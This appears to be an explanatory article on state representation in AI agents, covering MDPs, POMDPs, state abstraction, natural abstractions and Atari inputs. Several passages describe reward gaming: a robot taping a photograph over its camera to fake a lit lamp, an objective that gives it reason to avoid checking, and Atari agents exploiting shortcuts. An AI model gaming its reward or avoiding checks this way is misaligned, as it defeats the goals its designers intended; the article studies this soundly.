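# State representation in AI agents: how the description of the world an agent uses shapes its environment and its goals

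## States, observations and objectives

An agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions, usually to score well on some numerical measure. Its state representation is the description of the situation that it uses to make predictions and choices. Designers have used raw sensor readings, lists of objects, and vectors of numbers that a neural network learns. The representation affects how fast the agent learns and how much computation it needs. It also limits which differences the agent can register, and therefore which goals anyone can specify for it.

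The same world, meaning the physical situation itself, can be described in different ways. If a robot is in a room with a table and a lamp, a physicist could describe every molecule in the air, the furniture and the robot, using three numbers for its position and three for its velocity. This complete physical description is a microstate. A programmer would more likely list objects and their properties: a table by the window, a lamp on the table, the lamp switched on. The robot's camera produces a grid of pixels. At 640 by 480, with three colour values per pixel, the grid contains 921,600 numbers, none of which is labelled "lamp".

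Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from rewards, leaves open how states are represented. According to the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, states may be direct sensor readings or symbolic descriptions of objects in a room, and choosing among them is "more art than science". In one of its examples, a robot collects empty cans in an office. The part of the robot that makes high-level decisions uses only two states, battery high and battery low, neither of which includes the cans' locations.

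An observation is what the sensors deliver at one moment, such as a camera frame. A history is the sequence of past actions and observations, which Lu, Van Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit*, write as A₀, O₁, A₁, O₂ and so on. Histories grow without limit, so most agents compress them. Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, uses "agent state" for the internal picture that an agent infers from its history, and notes that it may not match the complete state of the environment. The agent state is a state representation that the agent builds for itself. The environment is everything that a given model places outside the agent. Where to draw that line is a choice, as the example of a robot with a notebook will show. The objective is the reward or utility function that the designers set the agent to maximise.

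### Two models of decision-making

The Markov decision process, or MDP, models an agent that sees the state. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define it by four items:

- S, a set of states of the world
- A, a set of actions
- T, a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state for every state and action
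- R, a reward function, which gives the expected immediate reward for taking an action in a state

At each step the agent observes the current state, acts, receives a reward and moves to a new state. It tries to maximise the expected sum of rewards, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward t steps away by γᵗ. The agent always knows the current state, though the effects of its actions may be uncertain.

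The model also requires the Markov property, which means that, given the current state and action, nothing earlier helps to predict the next state or reward. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats this as a restriction on the state, which must contain everything about the past that affects the future. A photograph of a lamp on a ten-minute timer would not meet this requirement, because it does not show how many minutes remain, and that affects what happens next.

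Real robots seldom get such a state. Kaelbling and colleagues describe one that navigates an office building where a corridor sometimes looks like a corner. They model such cases as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, which keeps S, A, T and R and adds a set of possible observations and an observation function O. O gives the probability of each observation, given the action just taken and the resulting state. The agent receives the observation, not the state. If it mapped its latest observation directly to an action, it would do the same thing in all places that look alike.

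Memory repairs much of this. In a POMDP the agent can keep a belief state b, a probability for every state of the world, and update it after each action a and observation o:

b′(s′) ∝ O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s)

The agent predicts the probability of each possible new state from its old probabilities and the action it took, multiplies each prediction by the probability of the observation given that state, and rescales the results so that they sum to one.

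Kaelbling and colleagues give an example with four squares in a row, where the third is the goal and the other three look identical. A move east succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes west, and a move into a wall leaves the agent in place. The agent starts by giving each of the three look-alike squares a probability of one third. It moves east and does not see the goal. This observation eliminates the one-third probability that it is on the goal square, leaving 0.067, 0.3 and 0.3 for squares 1, 2 and 4. Rescaled to sum to 1, the belief over the four squares is 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After the agent moves east again and still does not see the goal, the belief is 0.10, 0.164, 0 and 0.736. Neither observation distinguishes between the look-alike squares, but the agent can now tell that it is probably at the eastern end. A belief state computed this way contains everything the history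 can reveal about the current state, provided that the agent's model of the world is correct.

The reward function in this model takes the true state as its argument, although the agent never observes that state. Kaelbling and colleagues can define it this way because they study planning, where the agent starts with a complete and correct model and can work out its expected reward from its beliefs. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, by Russell and Subramanian, also separates what the agent perceives from what it is scored on. A "perceptual filter" turns the environment's state into a percept, the agent maps sequences of percepts to actions, and the utility function scores sequences of environment states. In their view, the utility function is external to the agent and defines the problem that the designer has to solve.

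Lu and colleagues describe the environment without using states. An agent and its environment interact only through actions and observations, so the designer can treat the environment as a rule that gives the probability of the next observation after any history. Reward is then a function of the history, the latest action and the observation that follows. This has the advantage that the agent can always compute its own reward, but the designer can no longer make "the lamp is on" an objective, except to the extent that the history determines whether it is on.

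*Agents over cartesian world models*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, sorts utility functions by their inputs, which can be environment states, observations, the agent's internal states, actions, or a mixture. The two kinds that matter most here are observation-based objectives, which are computed from what the sensors show, and environment-based objectives, which are computed from the modelled state of things outside the agent.

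### Cells, and the goals that survive them

A representation is a map f that assigns a description f(w) to each microstate w in the set W of all microstates. All the microstates with the same description form a cell, and every microstate belongs to exactly one cell. Researchers in reinforcement learning apply the same construction to the states of an MDP and call it "state abstraction". In an example from *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), only an agent's y coordinate matters to the task, so the map drops the x coordinate and all positions with the same y become one abstract state.

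When an agent relies on sensors, the map f from world states to internal representations has two stages. *Algebras of actions in an agent's representations of the world* (2023) writes the sensing stage as b, which maps world states to observations, and the inference stage as h, which maps observations to internal representations, so f(w) = h(b(w)). If two world states produce the same observation, so that b(w₁) = b(w₂), then h gives them the same representation, however sophisticated h is. Better processing of an image can extract more of its content, but it cannot distinguish two situations that produced the same image.

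Let g be a goal, written as a function that gives each microstate a value, such as 1 if the lamp is on and 0 if it is off. A representation f can express g exactly if there is a function k on descriptions such that k(f(w)) = g(w) for every microstate w. The later cases rely on the rule that such a k exists if and only if g takes the same value on all the microstates in each cell. If two microstates share a description but g gives one of them 1 and the other 0, k would have to return both values for the same input. If g is constant on every cell, k can return that constant. A goal may be expressible over pixels by this rule even if nobody knows how to write the formula.

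When a goal varies within a cell, merging the cell's states leaves only an average. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (2017) sets a cell's reward to a weighted average of its members' rewards. If a cell holds one state with reward 1 and another with reward 0, with weights 0.9 and 0.1, the agent's model assigns 0.9 to both. A natural choice of weight is how often the agent visits each member, but that frequency changes with the agent's behaviour, so an average that was accurate during training can be badly wrong once the agent acts differently. *Scaling Marginalized Importance Sampling to High-Dimensional State-Spaces via State Abstraction* (2022) avoids this problem by assuming that all members of a cell have the same reward, so the weights make no difference. This assumption applies the rule above to rewards. When merging is harmless for prediction and choice is a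 separate question, which the example of a room of air will help to explain.

### Abstraction barriers

Sometimes an agent or a programmer could use the finer description but chooses not to. Software engineers call the line between the coarser and finer descriptions an abstraction barrier. Course slides titled *abstraction barriers*, following Abelson and Sussman's textbook *Structure and Interpretation of Computer Programs*, define it as what separates the use of an abstraction from its implementation.

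The book's example, in the edition that Source Academy hosts, is a small package for fractions. Programs above the barrier add and multiply fractions through a few supplied functions, while code below it stores each fraction as a pair of whole numbers. That code may reduce 6/8 to lowest terms when it builds the fraction, or it may store 6 and 8 and reduce them whenever a program reads the numerator. The numerator is 3 either way, and programs above the barrier run unchanged. The stored pairs (6, 8) and (3, 4) therefore lie in the same cell, and nobody can state the goal "store every fraction in lowest terms" using only the numerator and denominator functions.

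An agent has an abstraction barrier when it uses only a coarser description of the world and never the detail that implements it. In software, a programmer keeps to such a barrier by convention and can read the underlying code when the convention is unhelpful, but an agent whose sensors merge two situations has no comparable way to look up the detail that distinguishes them.

### A lamp and a photograph

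Suppose now that the robot's task is to keep the lamp on, and that the lamp is the only light in the room. Someone may have taped a photograph of a lit lamp over the camera lens. Assume the photograph is good enough, and glows enough, to give exactly the image that a lit lamp would give. There are four kinds of situation:

| Lamp | Photograph over lens | Image | "The image is bright" | "The lamp is on" |
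|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | no | bright | true | true |
| on | yes | bright | true | true |
| off | yes | bright | true | false |
| off | no | dark | false | false |

Each row covers an enormous number of microstates, and single images divide them into two cells, bright and dark. "The image is bright" is true throughout the bright cell and false throughout the dark one, so the designer can write it as a function of a single image. "The lamp is on" is false throughout the dark cell but can be true or false in the bright one, so no function of a single image can express it. A robot rewarded for bright images would do equally well by pressing the switch or taping up the photograph.

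Arbital's *Environmental goals*, an article from an online encyclopedia with many entries on AI alignment, describes a similar case. The designers want an apricot on a plate, and the agent receives video of the room and a signal from a human who presses a button on seeing an apricot. This works as long as a real apricot is the only way to get the button pressed. It may fail once the agent can make convincing fakes or put a screen in front of the camera.

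A list of objects with an entry for "lamp: on" makes the robot's goal easy to write, but the entry is only as informative as the data used to fill it in. If the robot fills it in from single camera images, the entry can't distinguish situations that look the same in those images. "Lamp: on" then records only that the image is bright, not that the lamp is lit. Xerox PARC's *LispCourse #24* (1985) remarked on how often programmers blur the distinction between data structures and the real-world objects they represent.

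A history of images can distinguish situations that a single image cannot. Suppose the robot's lens was clear and the image dark, then a hand appeared with a photograph, and the image was bright from then on. The last image is the same as in a room with a lit lamp and a clear lens, but the histories differ. The same rule applies with sequences of microstates in place of microstates and histories in place of images. If the record begins with a clear lens and every later change to the lamp or the lens leaves a trace in it, each history fits only one answer, and "the lamp is on" becomes expressible. If someone can work the switch unseen behind the photograph, or taped the photograph up before the robot started recording, some histories still fit both answers.

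In those remaining cases the robot can assign a probability to the lamp being on. Suppose the lamp is on half the time and, independently, the photograph is in place one time in ten. The probability of a bright image is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55, and the probability that the lamp is on, given a bright image, is 0.5/0.55, or about 0.91. A robot that remembers that the room was dark just before the photograph arrived should ignore the brightness. Its probability that the lamp is on is then the chance that someone has since switched it on, say 0.05.

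Such a probability describes the robot's evidence, whereas the goal concerns the lamp. The two are easy to confuse because the same number is used for both. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) proposes that an agent first infer a model of its environment and then compute utility from the model. For a hidden true-or-false variable, Hibbard weights the utility of each value by its probability given the history. If a lit lamp is worth 1 and an unlit one 0, the result is the probability that the lamp is on. He insists that such a utility function must depend on the agent's actions as well as its observations. Suppose the robot sees a dark image and tapes up the photograph itself. A rule based only on the latest image raises the probability from 0 to 0.91. A calculation that includes the robot's own action leaves it at 0, so the robot gains nothing by taping up the photograph.

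With a correct model and a complete memory, maximising the average final probability that the lamp is on leads to the same choices as maximising the chance that it is on, but this agreement is easily lost. For example, if the robot receives a reward of 1 for every step at which its probability is at least 0.9, and it sees a bright image with no history, its probability is 0.91 and it gets the reward. Checking the lens would reveal an unlit lamp one time in eleven, and the robot would then lose a reward, so this objective gives it a reason not to check. An objective about the lamp gives it a reason to check if the switch is a toggle, because the robot needs to know whether the lamp is off before pressing the switch.

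## A room of air: molecules or temperature

The photograph over the robot's lens caused a problem because it made two situations that the robot needed to tell apart look the same. Treating different situations as the same is usually harmless, and no agent could act without doing it. A controller that must keep a room at 20 degrees Celsius by switching a heater on and off could in principle work from the microstate of the air. Real thermostats use only the temperature, which is the same for a vast number of microstates.

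### What a microstate would cost

A room of 50 cubic metres at 20 degrees and normal pressure holds about 2,080 moles of air, or 1.25 × 10²⁷ molecules. At six numbers per molecule, the microstate has 7.5 × 10²⁷ numbers, not counting the molecules' rotation. At four bytes a number, one snapshot takes up 3 × 10²⁸ bytes. An uncompressed high-definition video frame, 1,920 by 1,080 pixels at three bytes each, takes up 6.2 megabytes. The snapshot is therefore as large as 4.8 × 10²¹ frames, which is about 2.5 trillion years of video at 60 frames a second.

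A bigger memory helps little, because memory is made of atoms too. A kilogram of silicon contains about 2 × 10²⁵ atoms, so a controller of that weight has one atom for every 60 or so molecules in the room. John Wentworth, a researcher trying to describe abstraction mathematically, makes the same point about people in episode 15 of AXRP, an interview podcast on AI safety research. He says the atoms in a human body cannot encode both their own states and those of everything else, unless everything else has some extremely simple structure.

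Measuring the microstate is no easier than storing it. An instrument that located one molecule every nanosecond would need 40 billion years to locate every molecule in the room. Each reading would also be out of date before the next one, since a molecule of air collides about seven times per nanosecond.

Instruments also have limited precision. Wentworth's example is a billiard table, where someone with a ruler and a good eye can locate a ball to about a tenth of a millimetre, so they would not notice a shift of one nanometre. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, asks how anyone can be uncertain if physics is deterministic. Wentworth answers that many states of the table produce the same observation, even if no two states ever lead to the same later state. The sensing map b, introduced earlier, merges states in this way.

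Even if the controller had the microstate, it would still have to predict what the molecules do next. This is difficult because of chaos, the rapid growth of small differences. Wentworth says that each collision on the billiard table roughly doubles the error. At that rate, an error of one nanometre exceeds the width of a ball after 26 collisions.

Gas molecules are much harder to predict. The French mathematician Émile Borel argued in 1914 that moving a gram of matter by a centimetre, far beyond the solar system, would completely change the paths of gas molecules on Earth within a second of the change in gravity arriving. According to Gizmodo's *The physical limit of trick shots in billiards*, the physicist Michael Berry later calculated that uncertainty about a single electron makes a system of molecules unpredictable after 60 collisions. Hammett, in *Chaos intro billiard balls GWH*, gives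 about the same number for air at room temperature and pressure, with the electron at the edge of the universe.

A rough calculation shows why so few collisions are enough. A molecule of air travels about 70 nanometres between collisions and has a radius of about 0.2 nanometres. If it arrives a tiny distance of δ nanometres to one side of its expected path, it strikes a slightly different point on the other molecule's curved surface, and its new direction is off by about δ/0.2 radians. Over the next 70 nanometres, that angle produces a sideways error of about 70 × δ/0.2, or 350δ, nanometres. After n collisions, the error is about 350ⁿ × δ nanometres.

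An electron 10²⁶ metres away, roughly ten billion light years, pulls on two neighbouring molecules with almost exactly the same force. The difference shifts them relative to each other by about 10⁻¹⁴⁵ metres in the time between two collisions. Each collision multiplies this shift by about 350, so after about 53 collisions it has grown by a factor of about 2 × 10¹³⁵, to the radius of a molecule. Molecules that would have collided now miss each other. Gizmodo gives the time as milliseconds, but at seven billion collisions a second, even 60 collisions take less than ten nanoseconds.

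Each collision uses up about two and a half decimal digits of precision. Predicting where every molecule will be one second from now would require knowing each starting position and velocity to about 18 billion digits. Quantum mechanics rules out that precision, and recording it would again multiply the storage needed. Computer models run out of precision almost at once. *How does the evolution become irreversible?* describes a gas simulation in which numbers with 15 significant figures kept the motion reversible for not much more than two collisions per particle.

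### When temperature is enough

The thermostat avoids these problems because it doesn't need the position of any molecule. Real gases that start in many different conditions approach the same distribution of speeds, as *How does the evolution become irreversible?* also notes, and the temperature determines that distribution. The air in the room weighs about 60 kilograms and takes about 60 kilojoules to warm by one degree, not counting the walls and furniture. If the room loses 50 watts for each degree it is warmer than outdoors, keeping it at 20 degrees when it is 5 degrees outside takes 750 watts, so a one-kilowatt heater must run for 45 minutes in each hour. The controller can calculate this from the two temperatures and a few constants.

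Reinforcement learning has an exact condition for merging of this kind. Let s₁ and s₂ be any two states in the same cell, with R the reward function and T the transition function. For every action a and every cell C:

R(s₁, a) = R(s₂, a)

Σ T(s₁, a, s′) = Σ T(s₂, a, s′), with both sums over the states s′ in C

The two states must give the same immediate reward and the same chance of moving to each cell, though they may lead to different states within a cell. If this condition holds, an agent that knows only its current cell can predict the cell and reward at every later step as well as an agent that knows the exact state.

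Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, call this condition model-irrelevance and place it at the top of a hierarchy. The rest of the hierarchy uses Q-values. For a policy π, which is a rule for choosing actions, Qπ(s, a) is the expected discounted total of rewards if the agent takes action a in state s and follows π afterwards. Q* is the same quantity when the agent acts as well as possible afterwards. From strictest to loosest, the conditions on two states in a cell are:

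- model-irrelevance: equal rewards and equal chances of moving to each cell
- Qπ-irrelevance: equal Q-values for every action under every policy
- Q*-irrelevance: equal Q*-values for every action
- a*-irrelevance: a shared best action, with the same Q*-value in both states
- π*-irrelevance: a shared best action, whatever its value

Each condition follows from the one above it, so a condition lower on the list lets an agent merge at least as many states. If γ is 0.9, for example, Qπ-irrelevance can merge a state that gives a reward of 0.9 now with one that gives a reward of 1 a step later, provided the agent's choices affect neither reward. It can do so because the discounted totals are equal, even though the immediate rewards differ.

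The lower conditions are easier to see with numbers. Suppose a controller has one action left, and its expected rewards in four states are as follows:

| State | Heat | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 |
| B | 10 | 4 |
| C | 10 | 7 |
| D | 8 | 7 |

Under Q*-irrelevance, A and B can share a cell. Under a*-irrelevance, C can join them, because heating is also the best action in C and has the same value, 10. Under π*-irrelevance, D can join as well.

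Adding D causes a problem one step earlier. Suppose the controller can move to A for no immediate reward or to D for an immediate reward of 1, with no discounting. Moving to A earns 10 in total, and moving to D earns 9. If A and D share a cell, the controller's model gives them the same future value, so the controller chooses D for the immediate reward and earns less overall. Li, Walsh and Littman prove that planning with merged states still gives optimal behaviour under the other four conditions, but not always under π*-irrelevance. The looser conditions can also be hard to check in practice. To check Q*-irrelevance directly, for example, a designer has to know the optimal Q-values, which usually means having already solved the problem.

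### The same air under three goals

Whether a cell is safe depends on the goal, because all five conditions involve rewards. If the controller receives a reward of 1 whenever the room is within half a degree of 20, all microstates with the same temperature earn the same reward, so the first half of model-irrelevance holds exactly.

The second half holds only approximately. A room that is 30 degrees on one side and 10 on the other averages 20, but if its only window is on the cold side, it loses heat more slowly than a room at 20 degrees throughout. The designer can add a second thermometer to distinguish the two rooms, or accept a small error. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* shows that if Q*-values within a cell differ by at most ε, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, acting on the cells loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ)² in total reward. With γ at 0.99, this is 20,000ε. Since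 the agent can collect at most 100, the bound is informative only when ε is below 0.005.

Suppose the controller's goal is instead to keep one marked molecule in the left half of the room. At any temperature, the molecule is on the left in about half of the microstates. A controller that represents only the temperature therefore assigns a probability of one half to the molecule being on the left, whatever action it takes, and has no reason to prefer one action to another.

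Adding an entry for "left" or "right" lets the description express this goal, but the current entry is a poor predictor of later ones. A molecule a micrometre from the middle of the room is likely to cross much sooner than one by the left wall, although both are recorded as "left". Recording the molecule's position more finely helps for a while, until collisions make that record useless too. A partition across the room would help the controller more than a better description would.

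The goal "no poisonous gas" fails for a different reason. Suppose the heater burns gas and its flue is blocked. Air with 1,000 parts per million of carbon monoxide, enough to kill within hours, can have exactly the same temperature as clean air. A controller that represents only temperature will run the heater whenever the room cools, adding more carbon monoxide. Representing one more number, the concentration of carbon monoxide, is enough to fix this without the microstate. The concentration changes slowly enough for the controller to act on it, because collisions move the carbon monoxide molecules around without changing how many there are.

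### Would other minds choose the same summaries?

Temperature and concentration look like features of the air that any competent observer would pick out. Wentworth proposes roughly the same for the world in general. His natural abstraction hypothesis, as he describes it on AXRP, is that many different kinds of minds in our world will converge on roughly the same abstractions, and that these are mostly the ones humans already use. He also hypothesizes that these abstractions come mostly from information that remains relevant at a distance, since little of the detail in any small part of the world reaches parts far away.

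Wentworth's standard example is a gas in a box. In *The Plan* (2025), he argues that any uncertainty about the molecules grows exponentially until the only information left is the conserved quantities, such as the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box. After a short time, the best available prediction is a standard statistical distribution that depends on those few numbers. This holds for a human, an alien or a superintelligence, because the argument relies on the physics of the gas and assumes little about the observer beyond imperfect initial knowledge.

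The telephone theorem extends this beyond gases to worlds where things interact directly only with their neighbours. If we draw a surface around an object, then a larger surface around the first, and so on outwards, the inside can affect the outside only through each surface. Any information that still gets through as the surfaces become arbitrarily distant must be preserved almost perfectly at each further step, because even a small loss at every step would eventually destroy it.

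Wentworth's more recent work, mostly from 2023 and 2024, is about what he calls natural latents, which are summaries of a system that meet two conditions. The first, redundancy, is that many separate parts of the system each reveal the summary. The second, mediation, is that once an observer knows the summary, one part gives no further information about the others. In still air at an even temperature, a single cubic millimetre contains about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ molecules, enough to determine the temperature of the whole room to about a millionth of a degree, so temperature is highly redundant. It also mediates, because someone who knows it learns almost nothing about molecules by the door from the exact motions of molecules by the window. According to Wentworth, a summary that meets both conditions contains all the information that propagates between the parts.

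If a thermometer's errors follow a normal distribution, a thousand readings of the same temperature can be reduced to their mean and standard deviation with no loss of relevant information. The Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem in statistics states that, under certain conditions, such a summary can stay the same size as readings accumulate only for one class of distributions, the exponential family. This class includes the distributions that physicists use for gases. The original theorem covers repeated independent measurements, and Wentworth says on AXRP that he has extended it, with some conditions, to networks of causes and effects.

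The formal work leaves much of the hypothesis open. According to *The Plan*, natural latents may identify which variables belong in a law but reveal little about the law itself. For the thermostat, they might pick out the indoor and outdoor temperatures without giving the rule that connects them to the heater. They also do not determine how best to write a summary down, or how to produce a realistic microstate from one. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth says that his mathematics does not yet address which agents would converge, although this is the first part of the hypothesis, and that it cannot handle mathematical concepts such as groups, which seem as natural as any. The telephone theorem describes a limit at ever greater distances, so it is not enough on its own to show how much detail survives across a room.

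Wentworth cites babies as evidence that minds share a sense of what counts as a concept, because they can learn the word "apple" from one or two examples. A million-bit image has 2^1,000,000 possible forms, and a learner with no prior expectations would need about that many labelled examples to learn the right rule for "apple". Babies must therefore start with strong expectations about which groups of things words refer to. This is a good argument that the expectations exist, but it doesn't show where they come from. A baby shares a brain design and a way of life with the adults who coined the word, so human biology and the structure of the world would explain the result equally well.

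Neural networks raise a similar difficulty. Networks with different designs often learn similar features from photographs, but they may agree about dogs and chairs because they learned from the same kind of data. People took those photographs with cameras made to suit human eyes, and chose subjects that interested them and were about the size that people handle. Satellite images, medical scans and protein structures would add variety, though they too depend on human instruments and choices about what to record. *The Plan* proposes training networks of several designs on several datasets and looking for what their representations have in common. If all the datasets come from ordinary photographs and video, agreement will be weak evidence about minds in general. Networks trained only on the motions of molecules, or only on the motions of galaxies, would provide a harder test.

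The gas argument does not depend on networks, so the worry about shared data does not affect it. Its weak point is generalizing from a sealed box to everything else. Because energy is conserved, it is what remains for an observer who waits until the other information has faded, but how long to wait depends on the task. A noise-cancelling device in the same room needs the pattern of pressure waves, which dies away in about a second and which the thermostat can ignore. Wentworth accepts a version of this objection. He says an observer in the path of a directional antenna may receive a whole television programme while one elsewhere gets nothing, so different directions can have different abstractions. He also allows that whales belong with fish for someone studying body shape, and with mammals for most other biological purposes.

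A critic can go further and say that all coarse-graining depends on the observer. To count the microstates of a gas, physicists divide a continuous range of positions and velocities into cells, and classical physics does not fix their size. The entropy, which measures that count, changes with the size chosen. This objection is weaker against Wentworth's examples, because energy, number of molecules and volume do not depend on the choice of cells.

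Chaos causes a more serious problem, because it can make coarse descriptions unpredictable as well as molecular ones. *Is a random box of gas predictable after 20 seconds?* describes a one-metre cube with one mole of argon, in which someone moves a single atom by an angstrom, a ten-billionth of a metre. The question is whether more than 51 per cent of the possible shifts would leave the same half of the box with more atoms after 20 seconds. One reader guesses in reply that the starting state's information about the answer decays exponentially and is almost worthless by then. "More on the left" is about as coarse as a description can be, with only two cells for the whole box, yet it appears to be unpredictable. The halves typically differ by about one atom in a trillion, so small disturbances can easily change which half holds more.

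If the atoms obey deterministic physics, each microstate leads to one definite result, and microstates in the same cell lead to different ones. The cell therefore violates model-irrelevance, the exact condition for merging states. But an agent that cannot measure the atoms precisely enough to tell those microstates apart would gain nothing from splitting the cell.

Weather matters more to people than an imbalance of one atom in a trillion. Hammett points out that no butterfly can make it snow in New York in July, but chaos can make it rain there six times that month instead of seven, or on the 28th instead of the 30th. July's typical temperature and the date of the rain are both coarse descriptions, but only the temperature stays predictable despite chaos. A farmer who wants rain on a particular day has a goal about a variable that is easy to observe and state but impossible to forecast far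 ahead.

Readers of *The Plan* raise two further doubts about human concepts. Wentworth asks why nearly every technical description is a diagram with a few parts and connections. One reader answers that people can't keep track of many interacting causes at once. A diagram of why methanol freezes at −98 degrees rather than −96 would need far too many arrows, although a simulation of the molecules gives the answer. A mind with a larger working memory might not need our simplifications. Another reader accepts that natural abstractions exist but doubts that they include "love" or "humour", which may depend on how human minds work. That would matter even if every mind agreed about gases. A designer who wants an agent to pursue a goal involving love or humour needs a representation that can express it, and an agent might predict the physical world accurately without one.

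## Atari games: screen, memory or learned state

A programmer can record almost everything about a game in progress on the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977 with only 128 bytes of memory. Researchers use its games to test agents, and have represented the state as the screen image, the contents of memory, a list of objects, or a vector that the agent learns. The games are small enough that researchers can check what each representation leaves out.

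### Screen and memory

Most of the experiments use the emulator that *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) describes, which lets an agent move the joystick and read either the screen or the memory. The screen is 160 pixels wide and 210 high, with seven bits of colour per pixel, so each image takes up 29,400 bytes, about 230 times the size of the memory. Most of the image is repetition, because one byte that stores a paddle's height can determine the colours of dozens of pixels.

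The full state includes slightly more than the 128 bytes. To save a game in progress, the emulator also stores the registers and address counters, which hold the values the chips are working on and the place they have reached in the program. The program is stored on the cartridge and never changes. It usually takes up 2 to 4 kilobytes, according to *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning and games. The emulator can calculate every later screen from the saved state, the program and the joystick movements.

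One screen leaves out information that the memory holds. Suppose the ball in Pong, a table-tennis game, is 60 pixels to the left of the agent's paddle. If it was two pixels further left one frame ago, it is approaching and will arrive in 30 frames, or half a second. If it was two pixels further right, it is heading for the opponent. The current screen is the same in both cases. The memory, however, has a cell that controls the ball's horizontal speed. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) used this cell to modify the game. "The ball is approaching" can therefore be defined from one snapshot of the memory but not from one screen.

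In 2013 the AI company DeepMind introduced the deep Q-network, or DQN, a neural network that learns Q-values from the last four frames shown on the screen. Two frames are enough to calculate a velocity, but more frames help with games that flicker because they draw certain objects only every few frames. *Learning from the memory of Atari 2600* (Sygnowski and Michalewski, 2016) gives the example of Space Invaders, where an enemy's shots appear only in every second frame, so an agent that saw only the other frames would never see them.

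Four frames still cover only a moment of play. *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning* (2015) notes that the games are deterministic, so the entire history determines the next screen. Most agents, however, use only the last few screens. Newer experiments often add randomness by making the emulator repeat the agent's previous action a quarter of the time.

The first DQN beat an expert human player at Breakout, Enduro and Pong, but scored far below one at Seaquest, Q\*bert and Space Invaders. By 2020, agents had passed human scores in every game in the standard benchmark.

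### Playing from the memory

The memory looks like the better input, since it is small, nearly complete and free of flicker. Sygnowski and Michalewski tested it by training networks on three games with the DQN method. One network received the screen, as in DeepMind's 2013 design. Two others received only the 128 bytes, and had two and four hidden layers. After each stretch of training, the researchers tested a network for 10,000 steps. These are the average scores per game in each network's best test:

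| Input | Breakout | Seaquest | Bowling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen | 213 | 1,808 | 54 |
| Memory, two hidden layers | 100 | 1,360 | 58 |
| Memory, four hidden layers | 178 | 2,680 | 66 |

In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks, the screen network did best. In Seaquest, where the player controls a submarine that shoots enemies and rescues divers, the larger memory network scored almost 50% more than the screen network. Both memory networks did slightly better than the screen network at Bowling, though all three played it badly.

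The scores varied a lot from one test to the next, so taking each network's best test overstates its performance. When the researchers repeated the Breakout tests with new random seeds and 100,000 steps, all the scores were about 30 per cent lower. The scores also depended on how long each action was held. When the smaller memory network held each action for eight frames instead of four, its Seaquest score rose from 1,360 to 2,064, but its Breakout score fell.

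Sygnowski and Michalewski also gave two networks both the screen and the memory. These networks scored 144 and 68 in Breakout, and 489 and 1,700 in Seaquest, all below the network given only the screen. A fuller description can be harder to learn from, even though a network can in principle learn to ignore an input.

The memory networks also failed to use some of their input. Sygnowski and Michalewski report that in Seaquest these agents did not take account of the counters for oxygen and rescued divers, even though running out of air kills the player. The screen network's design takes advantage of the fact that neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same object, whereas the bytes of memory are unlabelled and neighbouring ones may be unrelated. The screen network was already out of date in 2016, so the comparison is poor evidence about which input would suit a stronger method.

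### Lists of objects

Researchers have since also used the memory to produce descriptions that people can read. Earlier descriptions of this kind came from the pixels. *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning* uses one from previous work that divides the screen into 16 by 14 tiles and records which of 128 colours appear in each, giving 28,672 yes-or-no entries. Each tile is 10 by 15 pixels, so a ball can move several pixels without changing the description.

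*OCAtari* (2023) is a set of tools that supplies a list of objects and their positions instead. It lists only small objects that the agent can interact with, so it leaves out the background. This matters little in Pong, because an agent can learn from experience where the ball bounces. In Ms. Pac-Man, the maze is part of the background, so an agent that receives only the characters' positions may have trouble working out where the walls are.

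In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) built agents that start from such a list. Each agent calculates relations between objects, such as distances, and works out an object's speed from its current and previous positions. A small network learns to choose actions from these relations, and the researchers then convert it into a decision tree that a person can follow. On nine games, these agents scored at least as well as agents that learned from pixels.

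The decision tree for Pong compared the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. This works because the game's code makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball with a small delay. In 100,000 frames of random play, the heights of the opponent's paddle and the ball were 99.6 per cent correlated, so an agent can put its paddle in the right place by copying the opponent.

Delfosse and colleagues tested whether this mattered by making the opponent invisible while leaving it in play. Agents that had learned the normal game, from pixels or from objects, dropped to about the level of random play. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's choice, had not revealed this weakness. They highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect from an agent that plays properly, but they don't show how the network uses those pixels.

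*Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) had earlier reported that its Pong agent's map highlighted little except the agent's own paddle as the ball approached. Its explanation was that play is deterministic, so the agent had little need to watch the ball. Hiding the opponent is a better test than either set of maps, because it changes the game and lets researchers measure the effect.

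Copying the opponent and following the ball earn almost the same score in ordinary play, so training on the score does little to favor one over the other. This is simple to fix when the agent's input is a list of objects, because the list has an entry for the opponent that can be deleted, while a grid of pixels does not. Delfosse and colleagues deleted that entry, and the retrained agents could play both versions of the game.

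The list of objects also makes some objectives easier to write. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to her captive joey, but agents earn more points by staying at the bottom and punching monkeys. The researchers added a reward for progress towards the joey, and the agents then completed the level. In Skiing, the player has to pass between pairs of flags. A reward based on the distance to the two flags produced an agent that stopped between them, so the researchers also had to reward speed.

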